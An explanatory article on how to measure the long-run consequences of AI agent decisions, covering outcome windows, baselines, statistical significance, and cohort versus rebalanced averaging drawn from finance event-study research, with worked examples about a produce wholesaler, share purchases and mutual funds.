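# Measuring the Long-Run Consequences of AI Agent Decisions

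## What it takes to judge a decision by its later results

An AI agent is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that takes actions toward a goal instead of only answering questions. Businesses use agents to write software, order stock and trade shares. Some results are visible immediately, such as whether code passes its tests, but others take weeks or years to appear. For example, a cheap supplier contract can seem to save money at first but leave the warehouse empty three months later.

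Measuring the long-run consequences of an agent's decisions means estimating how much better or worse things turned out because of them. The problem is older than AI and belongs more to statistics than to computer science. An evaluator sees what happened after a decision but not what would have happened without it. Any one result may be luck, so the evaluator also has to combine the results of many decisions made at different times into one verdict. There are several defensible ways to combine them, and two evaluators who use different ones can reach opposite conclusions about the same agent, even with the same records and correct arithmetic.

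### Long tasks and late effects

AI researchers use "long-horizon" to mean two different things. Usually they mean a task that takes a lot of work to finish. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on language-model agents, measures a task's horizon by the number of decisions and actions between the start and a finish that someone can check. But the term can also describe a decision whose effects arrive late, however little work it took. A purchasing agent may turn down an order in ten seconds, and the decision may affect the company for a year.

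The best-known measure of performance on long tasks is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR introduced in March 2025. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, an agent that succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people two hours has a 50% time horizon of two hours.

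The strongest models have become hard to place on this scale. In May 2026, METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models were getting harder to measure. Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, not in how long an agent can run unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put the historical error at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the strongest models of the time.

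METR's time horizon does not measure late effects. The tasks are self-contained and scored by criteria that a program can check, so nothing that happens after the run can change the score. An agent that fixes a bug with a patch that passes every test gets full marks, even if the patch makes each later change to the software take twice as much work. A much longer time horizon would not capture this either. METR leaves open what a three-year time horizon would mean. It might mean that a system could do a three-year project entirely alone, or only that it could do so with a manager's usual feedback. In both cases the figure would describe how much work a system can do, which does not show how long the effects of its decisions last, since a decision made in five minutes can have effects for three years.

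In measuring consequences, *horizon* by itself means the length of time after a decision over which an evaluator counts the results.

### From a decision to a verdict

Suppose an agent buys produce for a wholesaler. On 3 March a restaurant expects 100 crates of tomatoes, but the agent can get only 90 at the normal price. An emergency supplier offers the other ten at $50 a crate, and the restaurant pays $30 under its contract. The agent buys 90 and delivers short, which avoids a loss of $20 a crate, or $200 in all. The restaurant doesn't complain, but two weeks later its weekly order drops from 100 crates to 80 and stays there. At a profit of $5 a crate, this costs the wholesaler $100 a week. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) builds delayed reactions of this kind into SMB Bench, a simulated wholesale business.

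To judge whether an agent chose well, an evaluator must record the decision, fix the period over which to measure its outcome, subtract a baseline, combine the decision with many others, and state the uncertainty of the result.

The record has to contain the date, the choice and the information the agent had that morning, including the offer of ten crates at $50. Without that information, the evaluator can judge the decision only in hindsight. Anyone who knows in June that the restaurant cut its orders can see that the expensive crates were worth buying, but the evaluator needs to determine whether the agent had reason to think so in March. The record also has to include routine decisions. If staff log only the deliveries that led to trouble, the evaluator can't tell how the agent usually decides.

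The outcome window is the fixed period over which results count. The short delivery looks like a gain of $200 after two weeks but a loss of $800 after twelve, because by then the wholesaler has lost ten weeks of business at $100 a week. An evaluator who picks the window after seeing the results can pick the verdict, so the window should be fixed beforehand. It should be long enough to include the slowest effect that matters, and the effects of a single choice can arrive at very different speeds. In *MerchantBench*, a simulation of a year of online selling, an agent can observe events at its suppliers promptly but learns the outcomes of customers' orders only after a delay. However, a longer window means a longer wait and includes more events that have nothing to do with the decision.

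To account for some of those events, an evaluator needs a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Suppose that similar restaurants, all with full deliveries, also cut their orders that spring, from 100 crates to 95. Then the short delivery explains only 15 of the 20 missing crates. The cost is $75 a week, or $750 over the ten weeks, and the decision's net loss is $550. The earlier figure of $800 included losses from a seasonal change that the agent didn't cause. The $550 estimate is only as reliable as the comparison with the other restaurants, and the evaluator can't check it by observing what would have happened after a full delivery.

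Even with a good baseline, the result of a single decision doesn't settle whether the decision was good, because something else may have affected it. The restaurant may have lost its chef, for example. So the evaluator combines many decisions, which means settling some seemingly minor questions, such as whether a $50 order should count as much as a $50,000 one. The evaluator must also choose whether to follow each decision from the start to the end of its own window (the cohort method) or to average, each month, all the decisions still inside their windows (the rebalanced method). Finally, the evaluator states the uncertainty as a range of values that are plausible given the data.

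The same steps are easier with shares. Suppose an agent buys a share for $50 on 3 March, and the evaluator has fixed a window of one year. The broker's log records the date and price. A year later the share trades at $54 and has paid a $1 dividend, a return of 10%. The evaluator might use a market index, which tracks the combined value of many shares, as the baseline. If the index earned 7% over the same year, the agent's choice beat it by 3 percentage points. The evaluator repeats this for each of the agent's other purchases, averages the differences and calculates a margin of error.

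The order of the steps matters because a later step can't correct a mistake in an earlier one. If a figure is calculated against the wrong baseline, for example, more data will narrow its margin of error but won't correct it.

### The arithmetic of returns

A *return* is the gain or loss on an investment as a percentage of its cost. The $50 share was later worth $55, including its dividend, so it returned 10%.

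*Compounding* means that each period's return applies to the amount left by the previous periods. Two years at 10% turn $100 into $121, not $120. The effect is larger when returns vary widely. If $100 rises 50% one year and falls 50% the next, it ends up as $75. The average yearly return is zero, but the investor has lost a quarter of the money. Both figures are correct, so an evaluator who combines results across time has to know whether the method produces the average return or the total return.

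People in finance measure small differences in *basis points*, each a hundredth of a percentage point. The gain of 3 percentage points over the index is 300 basis points, and a fee of 25 basis points on $10,000 is $25.

The *average* (or mean) is the sum of the results divided by their number, and the *median* is the middle result when they are sorted. For five purchases that return −10%, −5%, 0%, 5% and 60%, the average is 10% and the median is 0%. The average is higher because of the one purchase that returned 60%. Long-run share returns are often lopsided like this, since a share can lose at most 100% of its price but can gain many times that. The average is the better guide to how much money the agent made if it put the same amount into each purchase, while the median is closer to the result of a typical decision.

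### Telling skill from luck

Suppose now that the agent has bought 100 different shares and beaten the index by 3 percentage points on average. The individual results are widely scattered, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of one result from the average) of 20 points. The *standard error* measures how far the average itself is likely to be off through chance. For independent results it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results:

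standard error = 20 / √100 = 2 percentage points.

The customary 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average, here from roughly −1 to 7 points. The formula assumes that the results are independent. If the agent bought all 100 shares in the same week, one good or bad year for the market may have moved most of them together, making the true margin wider.

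The *t-statistic* is the average difference divided by its standard error, which here is 3 / 2 = 1.5. Researchers conventionally require a value of about 2 or more, or about −2 or less, before they report a difference. Most fund managers would be glad to beat the index by as much as this agent did, but its result falls short of that threshold.

That convention sets the *false-positive rate*, the chance of finding a difference when there is none, usually at 5%. An evaluator who tests 200 agents that are no better or worse than the index should expect to flag about ten, five as good and five as bad.

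*Power* is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If the agent's true advantage is 3 points and the standard error is 2, the power is only about 32%. With 400 independent purchases instead of 100, the standard error falls to 1 and the power rises to about 85%. At 32% power, an agent with that advantage fails the test about two times in three, so a failure is weak evidence that the agent has no skill.

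Some agents state probabilities instead of buying things, so they need a different score. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most common one in 1950, for weather forecasts. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An agent that gives an 80% chance that the restaurant will keep its order at 100 crates scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the order holds and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it drops. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

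Because the error is squared, an agent gets its best average score by reporting its actual estimate. If orders of this kind hold 80% of the time, an agent that says 80% will average 0.16 over many forecasts, while one that exaggerates and says 100% will average a worse 0.20.

### Why the methods come from finance, and where they fit badly

Most methods for judging decisions by their later results come from finance, largely because finance has the right records. A trade has a date and a price, and exchanges publish new prices every trading day afterward, whether the trade turned out well or badly. Scholars have used these records for more than half a century to study how shares perform after events such as mergers and new share issues. Since the 1990s they have argued in particular about how to measure performance over several years, including which companies make a fair baseline, how to weight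 small firms against large ones, and what to do when many measurement windows cover the same months. Anyone who evaluates an AI agent over a long period will face the same questions and can build on this work.

However, one serious weakness of the analogy is the lack of a market price. When a company loses an important customer, its shares tend to fall as soon as the news is out, because investors lower their estimate of what it will earn in the years ahead. Even a one-month return therefore includes a fallible forecast of much later events. The restaurant's goodwill has no such price, so the evaluator has to wait for the orders to shrink, and some of the evidence never reaches the books. Bansal and colleagues point out that sales logs do not show demand from walk-in customers who find the shelf empty. In other cases, the outcomes have no common unit. An agent that schedules hospital appointments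 affects waiting times and staff overtime, and somebody has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other.

Many agents also change the conditions that determine their later results. An index is a usable baseline for an investor who buys a few hundred shares of a large company, because the purchase hardly moves the price (a fund that buys millions of shares does move it) and the index would have done almost exactly the same without it. The purchasing agent, however, changes the business it buys for. Its short delivery in March reduces the restaurant's orders, the smaller orders change how much stock the agent needs in April, and April's profits determine how much cash it can spend in May. An evaluator who wants a baseline for the May decisions therefore has to choose whether to start from the real business or from one in which the ten crates arrived.

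## Cohort and rebalanced calculations from the same record

After dating the decisions, fixing their windows and choosing baselines, an evaluator has a table of results with a row for each decision and a column for each month. The evaluator can reduce this table to one figure in two standard ways. The cohort method combines the months in each row, then averages the results across decisions. The rebalanced method averages each column, then analyses the series of monthly averages. The order makes little difference when results add up, but when they compound, as returns do, the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions.

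Both methods come from event studies, the finance research on how shares perform after mergers and other dated events. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, counted 565 papers with event-study results in five leading journals between 1974 and 2000, about 200 of which used windows of a year or more. Kothari and Warner still found neither method clearly better.

### Following each decision to the end of its window

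In finance the cohort method goes by the name *buy-and-hold*, and its result for one case is the buy-and-hold abnormal return, or BHAR. "Abnormal" means only that the return differs from that of the benchmark, which is the finance word for a baseline. For case *i* and a horizon of *T* months:

BHAR_i = (1 + R_i1)(1 + R_i2)…(1 + R_iT) − (1 + R_B1)(1 + R_B2)…(1 + R_BT)

Here R_i1 is the case's return in the first month of its window, and R_B1 is the benchmark's return in the same month. The evaluator takes these steps:

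1. List every decision under evaluation and give them all the same horizon.
2. Pick a benchmark for each decision as of its date, for instance a company of similar size that had no such event.
3. Multiply together the monthly values of (1 + R) for the case, and do the same for the benchmark.
4. Subtract the benchmark's product from the case's product.
5. Average the differences over all the decisions and estimate the standard error.

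Suppose a share returns 10%, −5% and 4% in the three months after an agent buys it, while its benchmark returns 2%, 1% and −1%. A dollar in the share grows to 1.10 × 0.95 × 1.04 = $1.087, and a dollar in the benchmark grows to 1.02 × 1.01 × 0.99 = $1.020. The BHAR is the difference between the two returns, 6.7 percentage points.

Long windows share many of the same months, so their results tend to rise and fall together, and a standard error that ignores this is too small. *Managerial Decisions and Long-Term Stock Price Performance* (Mitchell and Stafford, 2000) reports that researchers who ignored it got test statistics up to four times too large.

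### Re-forming the set every month

The rebalanced method avoids that problem by making the month, not the decision, the unit of evidence. Fama (1998), in *Market efficiency, long-term returns, and behavioral finance*, traces it to two papers from 1974 and describes it for a five-year window. For any horizon of *T* months, the evaluator does the following:

1. For the first calendar month, list every decision made in the previous *T* months.
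2. Average that month's returns over the decisions on the list.
3. At the start of the next month, add the new decisions, drop those whose windows have closed, and take a fresh average.
4. Continue to the end of the record. This gives a time series with one number for each month.
5. Regress the series on benchmark factors and read off the intercept.

If a market slump hits all the open decisions in October, it appears once, in October's average. The month-to-month variation in the averages therefore reflects how much the decisions move together, and the evaluator can calculate the standard error from that variation.

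The regression in step 5 does the job that the matched company does in the cohort method. It estimates how much of the series comes from influences that affect all shares of a given kind. The usual version uses three factors that Eugene Fama and Kenneth French proposed in 1993:

R_p − R_f = a + b(R_m − R_f) + s·SMB + h·HML + e

R_p is the month's average return on the open decisions, R_f is the return on safe Treasury bills, and R_m is the return on the whole market. SMB ("small minus big") is the return on small companies' shares minus the return on large companies' shares. HML ("high minus low") is the return on shares of companies whose accounting value is high relative to their share price, minus the return on shares of companies where it is low. The regression estimates the sensitivities b, s and h, and e is the month's unexplained remainder. The intercept a, called *alpha* in finance,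 is the average monthly return that the factors don't account for.

Suppose an agent's open purchases earn an average of 1.20% a month more than Treasury bills. The market earns 0.70% more than bills, and the purchases have a sensitivity of 1.1 to it, which accounts for 0.77 percentage points. Small companies beat large ones by 0.20%, and a sensitivity of 0.5 to that difference accounts for another 0.10 points. The third factor averages 0.30%, and a sensitivity of 0.2 to it accounts for 0.06 points. Together the factors account for 0.93 points, leaving an alpha of 0.27% a month.

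The regression behind that figure treats sensitivities as constant, although the set of open decisions keeps changing. An agent that bought small manufacturers one year and large banks the next has no single sensitivity to the size factor. Fama gives an example from a well-known result, that companies perform poorly after they sell new shares. Between 1960 and 1993, their alpha was −0.38% a month with constant sensitivities but −0.24% when the sensitivities could vary, so more than a third of the apparent effect came from the assumption.

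The number of open decisions also changes from month to month, and an average of three decisions is much noisier than an average of three hundred. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Event Study Methodology*, Ang and Zhang (2015) handle this by giving months with more open decisions more weight in the regression. Whether to do so is part of a larger dispute about weighting.

### Two agents whose ranking depends on the method

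Suppose agents X and Y each make two choices on the same day and put $100 on each choice. The window is two months, and the benchmark earns nothing, so every gain or loss counts as abnormal.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | $100 becomes, if held |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, choice A | +100% | −50% | $100 |
| X, choice B | −50% | +100% | $100 |
| X, average | +25% | +25% | $100 |
| Y, choice C | +50% | +50% | $225 |
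| Y, choice D | −50% | −50% | $25 |
| Y, average | 0% | 0% | $125 |

The cohort method uses the last column. Both of X's choices end at their starting value, for a return of 0%. Y turns $200 into $250, a return of 25%, so Y is the better agent by this method.

The rebalanced method compounds the monthly averages. X's choices gain 25% on average in each month, and 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.5625, a return of 56%. Y's choices average zero in each month, for a return of 0%, so X is far ahead by this method.

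X's 56% gain comes from selling A just before it falls and buying B just before it rises. After one month, choice A is worth $200 and choice B is worth $50. An equal average in month 2 assumes equal amounts in both, so $75 has to move from A to B, leaving $125 in each. A then halves to $62.50 and B doubles to $250, for a total of $312.50. For Y, the same rule lowers the total because it moves $50 out of the choice that is about to gain another 50% and into the one about to halve again.

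With two periods, the gap between the methods has an exact form:

cohort return − rebalanced return = average of (r₁ − m₁)(r₂ − m₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are one choice's returns in the two months, and m₁ and m₂ are the average returns in those months over all the agent's choices. The right-hand side is the *covariance* between early and late results. For X, each choice is 75 points above the average in one month and 75 points below it in the other, so the gap is −0.75 × 0.75 = −0.5625. For Y, each choice is either 50 points above the average in both months or 50 points below it in both, so the gap is +0.25.

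The rebalanced figure is higher when choices that did well early do badly later, and the cohort figure is higher when they keep doing well. If early results don't predict later ones, the gap between the two figures averages about zero over many decisions.

Real share prices sometimes reverse their recent moves and sometimes continue them. Barber and Lyon (1997), in *Detecting long-run abnormal stock returns*, sorted US shares into ten groups by their return in each month from 1963 to 1994. The worst group lost 20.5% on average and then gained 3.26% the following month, while the best group gained 30% and then only 0.15%. Over longer periods the pattern can go the other way, and Fama cites evidence that shares with high returns over the past year tend to do well for another three to six months.

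Both calculations for X are correct. An owner who left the money where X put it broke even, and an owner who evened up the two holdings after a month made 56%, before trading costs. But the 56% depends on a transfer that X didn't make. If X is supposed to manage its holdings each month, the transfer is a separate decision and should appear in the record with a date. If the record shows only two purchases, reporting 56% as X's return credits it with a trade that nobody made.

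### How compounding enlarges an early gain

The cohort method has a distortion of its own. Fama illustrates it with an example that he credits to Mitchell and Stafford. Companies that had some event return 10% in the first year, while comparable companies return nothing. Over the next four years both groups return 100%. The event made no difference after the first year, but the BHAR keeps growing:

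(1.10 × 2.00) − (1.00 × 2.00) = 0.20

The yearly differences are 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points, so the whole effect falls in the first year. The BHAR gap still doubles, from 10 points after one year to 20 after five, and someone who plotted it year by year could easily conclude, wrongly, that the market took five years to absorb the news.

The same thing can happen to the tomato wholesaler. After the short delivery, the restaurant orders 80 crates a week, while similar restaurants order 95. If a good summer doubles everyone's orders, the restaurant takes 160 crates and the others take 190. The gap grows from 15 crates to 30 with no further damage to the relationship. The extra 15 crates are a real loss to the wholesaler, so the growing gap correctly measures the cost of the decision, but it doesn't show whether the customer is still getting angrier. An evaluator can check that with the ratio of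 the restaurant's orders to the others', which stays at 84%. Some studies of share returns likewise divide the final wealth from the cases by the final wealth from the benchmark instead of subtracting.

Fama's more general reason for testing monthly averages is that every benchmark is somewhat wrong, and compounding makes the error larger. Suppose an evaluator expects a type of share to return 0.5% a month when it normally returns 1%. A share that returns exactly 1% then appears to beat its benchmark by half a point each month. After five years the false BHAR is 1.01⁶⁰ − 1.005⁶⁰, or about 47 points. The rebalanced method has the same benchmark error, and with enough months even half a point will look statistically convincing, but the evaluator can at least see that the apparent effect is half a point a month.

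### The case for measuring what the holder gets

Fama accepts that compounded returns describe a long-term investor's experience better than monthly averages do, but he doesn't think they make a good test. Barber and Lyon give more weight to the investor's experience. In their example, a share returns 0% in one month and 44% in the next, while the benchmark returns 20% in both. The monthly differences are −20 and +24 points. Added together, they make the share seem 4 points ahead, but a dollar invested in either one grows to $1.44.

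Single shares swing more than an index does, and swings raise the average monthly return relative to what a holder ends up with. Barber and Lyon drew 10,000 share-years at random and compared the compounded result for each with the sum of its monthly differences from the index. Shares that only matched the index over the year had monthly differences that added up to about +5 percentage points. An evaluator who looked only at the monthly differences would wrongly report that these shares had beaten the index.

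Rebalancing is also possible for only some investors. *The (Large) Effect of Return Horizon on Fund Alpha* (Bessembinder, Cooper and Zhang, 2023) points out that when one investor sells winners to buy losers, somebody else has to take the other side. Apart from companies issuing and buying back shares, the market as a whole holds its positions. Many business decisions can't be rebalanced by anyone. For example, a wholesaler can't transfer half of one supplier contract's success to another contract.

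The cohort average doesn't always correspond to a strategy that anyone could have followed either. Kothari and Warner relay an objection from Eckbo, Masulis and Norli that an investor doesn't know in advance how many events there will be. To put an equal share of a fixed budget into each one, the investor would need to know in January how many purchases would come up by December. For an agent that buys when it sees an opportunity, the equal-weighted cohort average measures how good a typical dollar's worth of its choices was, but not what its account earned.

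### How rebalancing turns price noise into profit

X's choices really did reverse, but much of the month-to-month reversal in share records may be partly an artifact of how markets record prices. Dealers buy at one price (the bid) and sell at a slightly higher one (the ask). A closing price can be either, depending on whether the day's last customer was selling or buying.

Suppose a share is always worth $10. The bid is $9.90, the ask is $10.10, and each closing price is one or the other at random. When the close moves from the bid to the ask, the recorded return is a gain of 2.02%. When it moves back, the recorded return is a loss of 1.98%, because the same 20 cents is a smaller fraction of $10.10. Half the time the close doesn't change. The average recorded return is therefore a gain of 0.01% a day. A portfolio of many such shares, rebalanced daily on paper at the recorded prices, would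 grow by about 2.5% over 250 trading days, although none of the shares had changed in value. A real trader would lose money trying this, since customers buy at the ask and sell at the bid.

For an investor who buys and holds, the error enters once, between the first price and the last, and stays at 0.01% for the whole year, while with monthly rebalancing it enters twelve times. The bias therefore depends on how often the calculation resets the weights. It is largest for small companies, which have the widest gap between bid and ask prices.

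Researchers believed that shares of small companies earned much more than shares of large ones. In 1983, Blume and Stambaugh's *Biases in Computed Returns* recalculated the difference with buy-and-hold portfolios and found that it was half as large as previously reported. On average, all of the remaining difference came in January. Roll's *On computing mean returns and the small firm premium*, published the same year, also found that buy-and-hold portfolios gave a premium half the size of the one from rebalanced portfolios.

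The benchmark can still introduce the bias when an evaluator uses the cohort method. The published returns of an equal-weighted index assume regular rebalancing to keep every company's weight the same. An agent's purchases, held without rebalancing, are then compared with an index that includes paper profits. Canina, Michaely and colleagues (1998), in *Caveat compounder*, measured the problem in the standard US share database, maintained by the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP). Compounding the daily equal-weighted index gave returns almost 0.43% a month higher than the monthly version of the same index, or about 6% a year. With a benchmark inflated by that much, an agent that really beat the index by 3 points a year would appear to trail it by 3. Barber and Lyon's remedy is to compare each purchase with a single similar company and hold both in the same way.

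Some of the gain from rebalancing may be real. Plyakha, Uppal and Vilkov, in *Why Does an Equal-Weighted Portfolio Outperform Value- and Price-Weighted Portfolios*, attribute the higher alpha of equal-weighted portfolios to monthly rebalancing, which is in effect a bet on reversals. X's +56% can fairly be described as a reward for the same bet. To find out whether such a gain was available, an evaluator has to redo the calculation with prices at which someone could have traded.

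Noisy business records can produce the same bias without any dealers. Suppose a restaurant's true demand is 100 crates a week, but its orders alternate between 90 and 110, depending on what is left in the cold store. The recorded changes are +22.2% and −18.2%, which average 2% growth a week. After a year the restaurant still wants 100 crates a week, but an evaluator who averages percentage changes across many such customers will find that demand has grown.

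Sometimes the data supplier chooses the calculation for the evaluator. According to *Rewriting CRSP History* (2026), CRSP's older format treated dividends as if investors reinvested them at the end of the month. The newer format, the only one that CRSP has updated since 2025, compounds daily returns and reinvests each dividend on its ex-date, the first day on which a new buyer doesn't receive it. Suppose a share starts the month at $50, still trades at $50 on the ex-date of a $1 dividend, and then falls to $40. The month's return is −18% under the old rule and −18.4% under the new one, because the reinvested dividend fell along with the share. Two evaluators who apply the same method to the same shares can therefore get slightly different answers if they use different formats.

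### Why the average and the typical result part

Compounding also changes how results are distributed. Suppose a choice either gains 50% or loses 40% each period, with equal probability. Its average return is 5% a period, so over ten periods the average outcome is 1.05¹⁰ = 1.63, a gain of 63%. But the typical choice has five good periods and five bad ones, and 1.5⁵ × 0.6⁵ = 0.59, a loss of 41%. Only about 38% of such choices end up ahead. A few very large gains pull the average up. For example, ten good periods in a row multiply the starting amount by 58. Statisticians call a distribution like this *positively skewed*.

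Barber and Lyon found the same pattern in one-year share returns. In 200,000 random share-years, the average buy-and-hold abnormal return (BHAR) against an equal-weighted index was −0.48%, but the median was −7.23%, and only 42% beat the index. When they added up the monthly differences between share and index returns instead of compounding, 49% came out ahead. Farago and Hjalmarsson (2021) argue from the mathematics of compounding that the average is an even worse guide to the typical case over longer horizons.

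The best evidence over decades comes from mutual funds. Cooper, Bessembinder and Zhang (2022), in *Mutual Fund Performance at Long Horizons*, took 7,883 US share funds between 1991 and 2020 and compared each with SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks large American companies, over the same months. They then varied only the length of the period:

| Period over which returns compound | Share of results that beat SPY |
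|---|---|
| One month | 47.2% |
| One year | 41.1% |
| Ten years | 38.3% |
| Fund's full record in the sample | 30.3% |

A fund manager could quote the top row and a critic the bottom one, and both would be describing the same funds.

Fees contribute to the decline along with skewness, because luck can more easily offset a small, steady charge over a month than over twenty years. Cooper and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the funds' fees added back. The average fund then returned 394% over its full record, against 298% for SPY, but only 45.2% of the funds beat SPY. Before fees, an investor who had spread money equally over all the funds would have done well, while most investors who picked a single fund would have done worse than the market.

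An individual fund can also beat the market on average monthly return but trail it over the fund's lifetime. About one in six of the funds with above-market averages did. As in the +50%, −50% example, a fund with large swings needs a higher average to match the market's lifetime return.

Adjusting for market risk doesn't remove the problem. In their follow-up on alpha, Bessembinder and colleagues estimated from a single 30-year sample that 43.2% of funds had a positive alpha on monthly returns but only 30.4% did on ten-year returns. Compounding changes a fund's measured sensitivity to the market, and therefore how much of its return is attributed to the manager. In their example, two shares have zero alpha over very short periods, but an equal mix of them has a ten-year alpha of −38% if the investor holds it and −21% if the investor keeps rebalancing it. A monthly alpha of zero therefore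 doesn't mean that an agent's choices will look neutral to someone who judges them after ten years, even if that person rebalances.

Skewed results also make the usual significance test unreliable. A sample that includes a huge winner has a high average, but its standard deviation is also high, which holds the t-statistic down. If a sample misses the winners, its average is low and its standard deviation is misleadingly small. Barber and Lyon demonstrated this with 1,000 samples of 50 numbers each from a skewed distribution whose true average was 1. With a sound test, about 2.5% of the samples would have had averages significantly below 1, and another 2.5% significantly above. Instead, 6.6% were significantly below and none were significantly above. An evaluator with 50 skewed results will therefore tend to miss good agents and judge ordinary ones to be bad. Kothari and Warner expect this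 bias to fade in samples of several hundred if the results are independent.

Averaging the logarithms of the returns, which add up over time, doesn't solve the problem because it measures something else. It gives 0% for X and −25% for Y, even though Y's choices made $50 on $200. The logarithm of a near-total loss is a very large negative number and outweighs a big gain elsewhere. This can be the right measure for an owner who puts everything into one choice after another and can't survive a wipe-out, but it understates the result for an owner who spreads money over many choices. Barber and Lyon object to it for that reason, since if two shares make up an entire index and earn different returns, their log returns will on average fall short of the index's.

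The average suits an agent that makes many small choices from one pool of money, but the median matters more when each choice affects a different person. If an agent picks one pension fund for each of a thousand employees, a few very rich retirements don't make up for several hundred poor ones. A report of long-run results should give the average, the median and the share of decisions that beat their baselines, since any one of them alone can be misleading.

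### Outcomes that are not returns

Most agents don't produce returns, so an evaluator has to decide what to multiply and what to add. Compounding makes sense when each period's result applies to whatever the previous period left, as with customer retention. If a business keeps 90% of its customers one month and 90% of the remainder the next, it has 81% of the original customers left.

Suppose an agent writes the welcome offers for two groups of 100 subscribers. The first group loses nobody in two months. The second loses half its members each month and ends with 25. Under the cohort method, the agent has kept 125 of 200 subscribers, or 62.5%. The rebalanced method averages the two groups' retention rates each month, which gives 75% both times and compounds to 56%. The cohort figure is higher because results persist, as with agent Y. Nobody can refill the second group with subscribers from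 the first, so 62.5% is the correct share kept. The monthly figures are still useful for seeing when people leave.

Here the gap disappears if the evaluator counts people instead of groups. Of the 150 subscribers who remain in the second month, 125 stay, which is 83.3%. Multiplying 75% by 83.3% gives 62.5% again.

Software defect counts are added over time rather than multiplied. Suppose an agent reviews changes to a program, and the outcome of each approval is the number of defects that users report in that change over the next six months. Under the cohort method, the evaluator totals the defects for each change, subtracts the total for a similar change that a person reviewed, and averages the differences. Under the rebalanced method, the evaluator calculates each month's average defects per change across all changes approved in the past six months. If the same number of changes is open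 each month and every window is complete, six times the average monthly figure equals the average six-month total. Because nothing is multiplied, this is true whether results reverse or persist.

The regression needs more care because its intercept is the expected result when every factor is zero. In the financial version, every factor is a difference between two returns, so zero has a natural meaning, such as small companies doing no better than large ones. If an evaluator uses the number of users as a factor for defects, the intercept becomes the expected number of defects when the program has no users. It is better to analyse the difference in defects between the agent's changes and comparable human-reviewed ones, and to express the factors as differences too, such as how many more users the agent's changes reached. The intercept then estimates the difference in defects when both sets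 of changes reach the same number of users.

For other outcomes, compounding produces numbers with no useful meaning. If a shop goes from a loss of $10,000 to a profit of $20,000, the formula for percentage change gives −300%, even though the shop did $30,000 better. If an agent gets 90% of its answers right each month, its accuracy for the year is also 90%. Compounding would give 0.9¹² = 28%, which is the chance of getting twelve answers in a row right if the errors are independent. Monthly Brier scores, waiting times and satisfaction ratings have the same problem, because one month's score doesn't multiply the next. An evaluator should average these, or add them up if the total matters.

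Even when adding is the right method, the evaluator can add the wrong quantity. The restaurant cut its weekly order from 100 crates to 80 and left it there. Measured as weekly changes, this is one 20% fall followed by zeros, which averages less than 2% a week over twelve weeks, even though the restaurant orders 20 fewer crates every week. Measuring the change works for a share because the owner's whole loss occurs when the price drops. The wholesaler, however, loses the profit on the missing crates every week, so its evaluator should add up those crates.

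## How weights across decisions, periods and agents change the answer

An evaluator eventually averages the results, whether they compound or add, and the average depends on how much weight each result gets. The cohort method usually weights every decision equally, and the rebalanced method usually weights every month equally. An evaluator can also weight every dollar or every agent equally.

### Four averages of five decisions

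Suppose a company runs two agents, P and Q, that buy shares. Each decision has a one-month window, and its result is the return minus the baseline's return.

| Decision | Month | Agent | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January | P | $1,000 | +12% |
| 2 | February | P | $1,000 | −8% |
| 3 | February | P | $1,000 | −8% |
| 4 | February | P | $1,000 | −8% |
| 5 | February | Q | $16,000 | +2% |

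All four averages have the same form, in which rᵢ is the result of decision *i* and wᵢ is its weight:

average = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Only the weights differ:

- **Per decision:** wᵢ = 1. The five results add up to −10, so the average is −2.0%.
- **Per period:** wᵢ = 1 / (number of decisions in the same month). January averages +12% and February −5.5%, which gives +3.25%.
- **Per unit of money:** wᵢ = the money committed. The decisions gained $200 on $20,000, or +1.0%.
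- **Per agent:** wᵢ = 1 / (number of decisions by the same agent). P averages −3% and Q +2%, which gives −0.5%.

The owner of the $20,000 came out ahead of the baseline, so +1.0% is the right figure for the accounts. A client who gets one of these recommendations at random should expect −2.0%. The monthly figure applies to an owner who spends the same total every month, regardless of the number of purchases, and it gives half the weight to the single purchase in January. The per-agent figure applies to a buyer who will license one of the two agents without knowing which. The per-agent figure can differ greatly from the per-dollar figure in a large fleet, where a few agents may handle most of the money.

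Two of the four averages are gains and two are losses, so the evaluator should fix the weights beforehand, like the outcome window.

### Decisions that come in waves

The choice of weights matters most when decisions bunch together. Finance researchers have debated this for companies that sell new shares, which they tend to do in waves. Loughran and Ritter (2000), in *Uniformly least powerful tests of market efficiency*, argue that methods with different weights should give results that differ in a predictable direction. As Kothari and Warner explain the argument, executives sell shares when the market overvalues them, so the largest losses follow the months with the most sales. A method that counts all months equally gives those months too little weight and tends to miss the effect.

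Suppose an agent makes two decisions in each of ten quiet months, and they match their baselines. In each of two busy months it makes 40 decisions, and they fall short by 3 percentage points. The average over the 100 decisions is −2.4%, but the average over the 12 months is only −0.5%. The gap between them has an exact form:

per-decision average − per-period average = covariance of n and r / average of n

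Here n is the number of decisions in a month and r is that month's average result. The gap is negative when months with more decisions tend to have worse average results.

*Evaluating Value Weighting* (Lamont, 2002) makes a similar split for newly listed companies, separating the return they would have contributed at a fixed weight from the effect of timing. These companies reduced the whole market's return mostly through timing, because they made up an unusually large share of the market just before periods when both they and older companies did badly.

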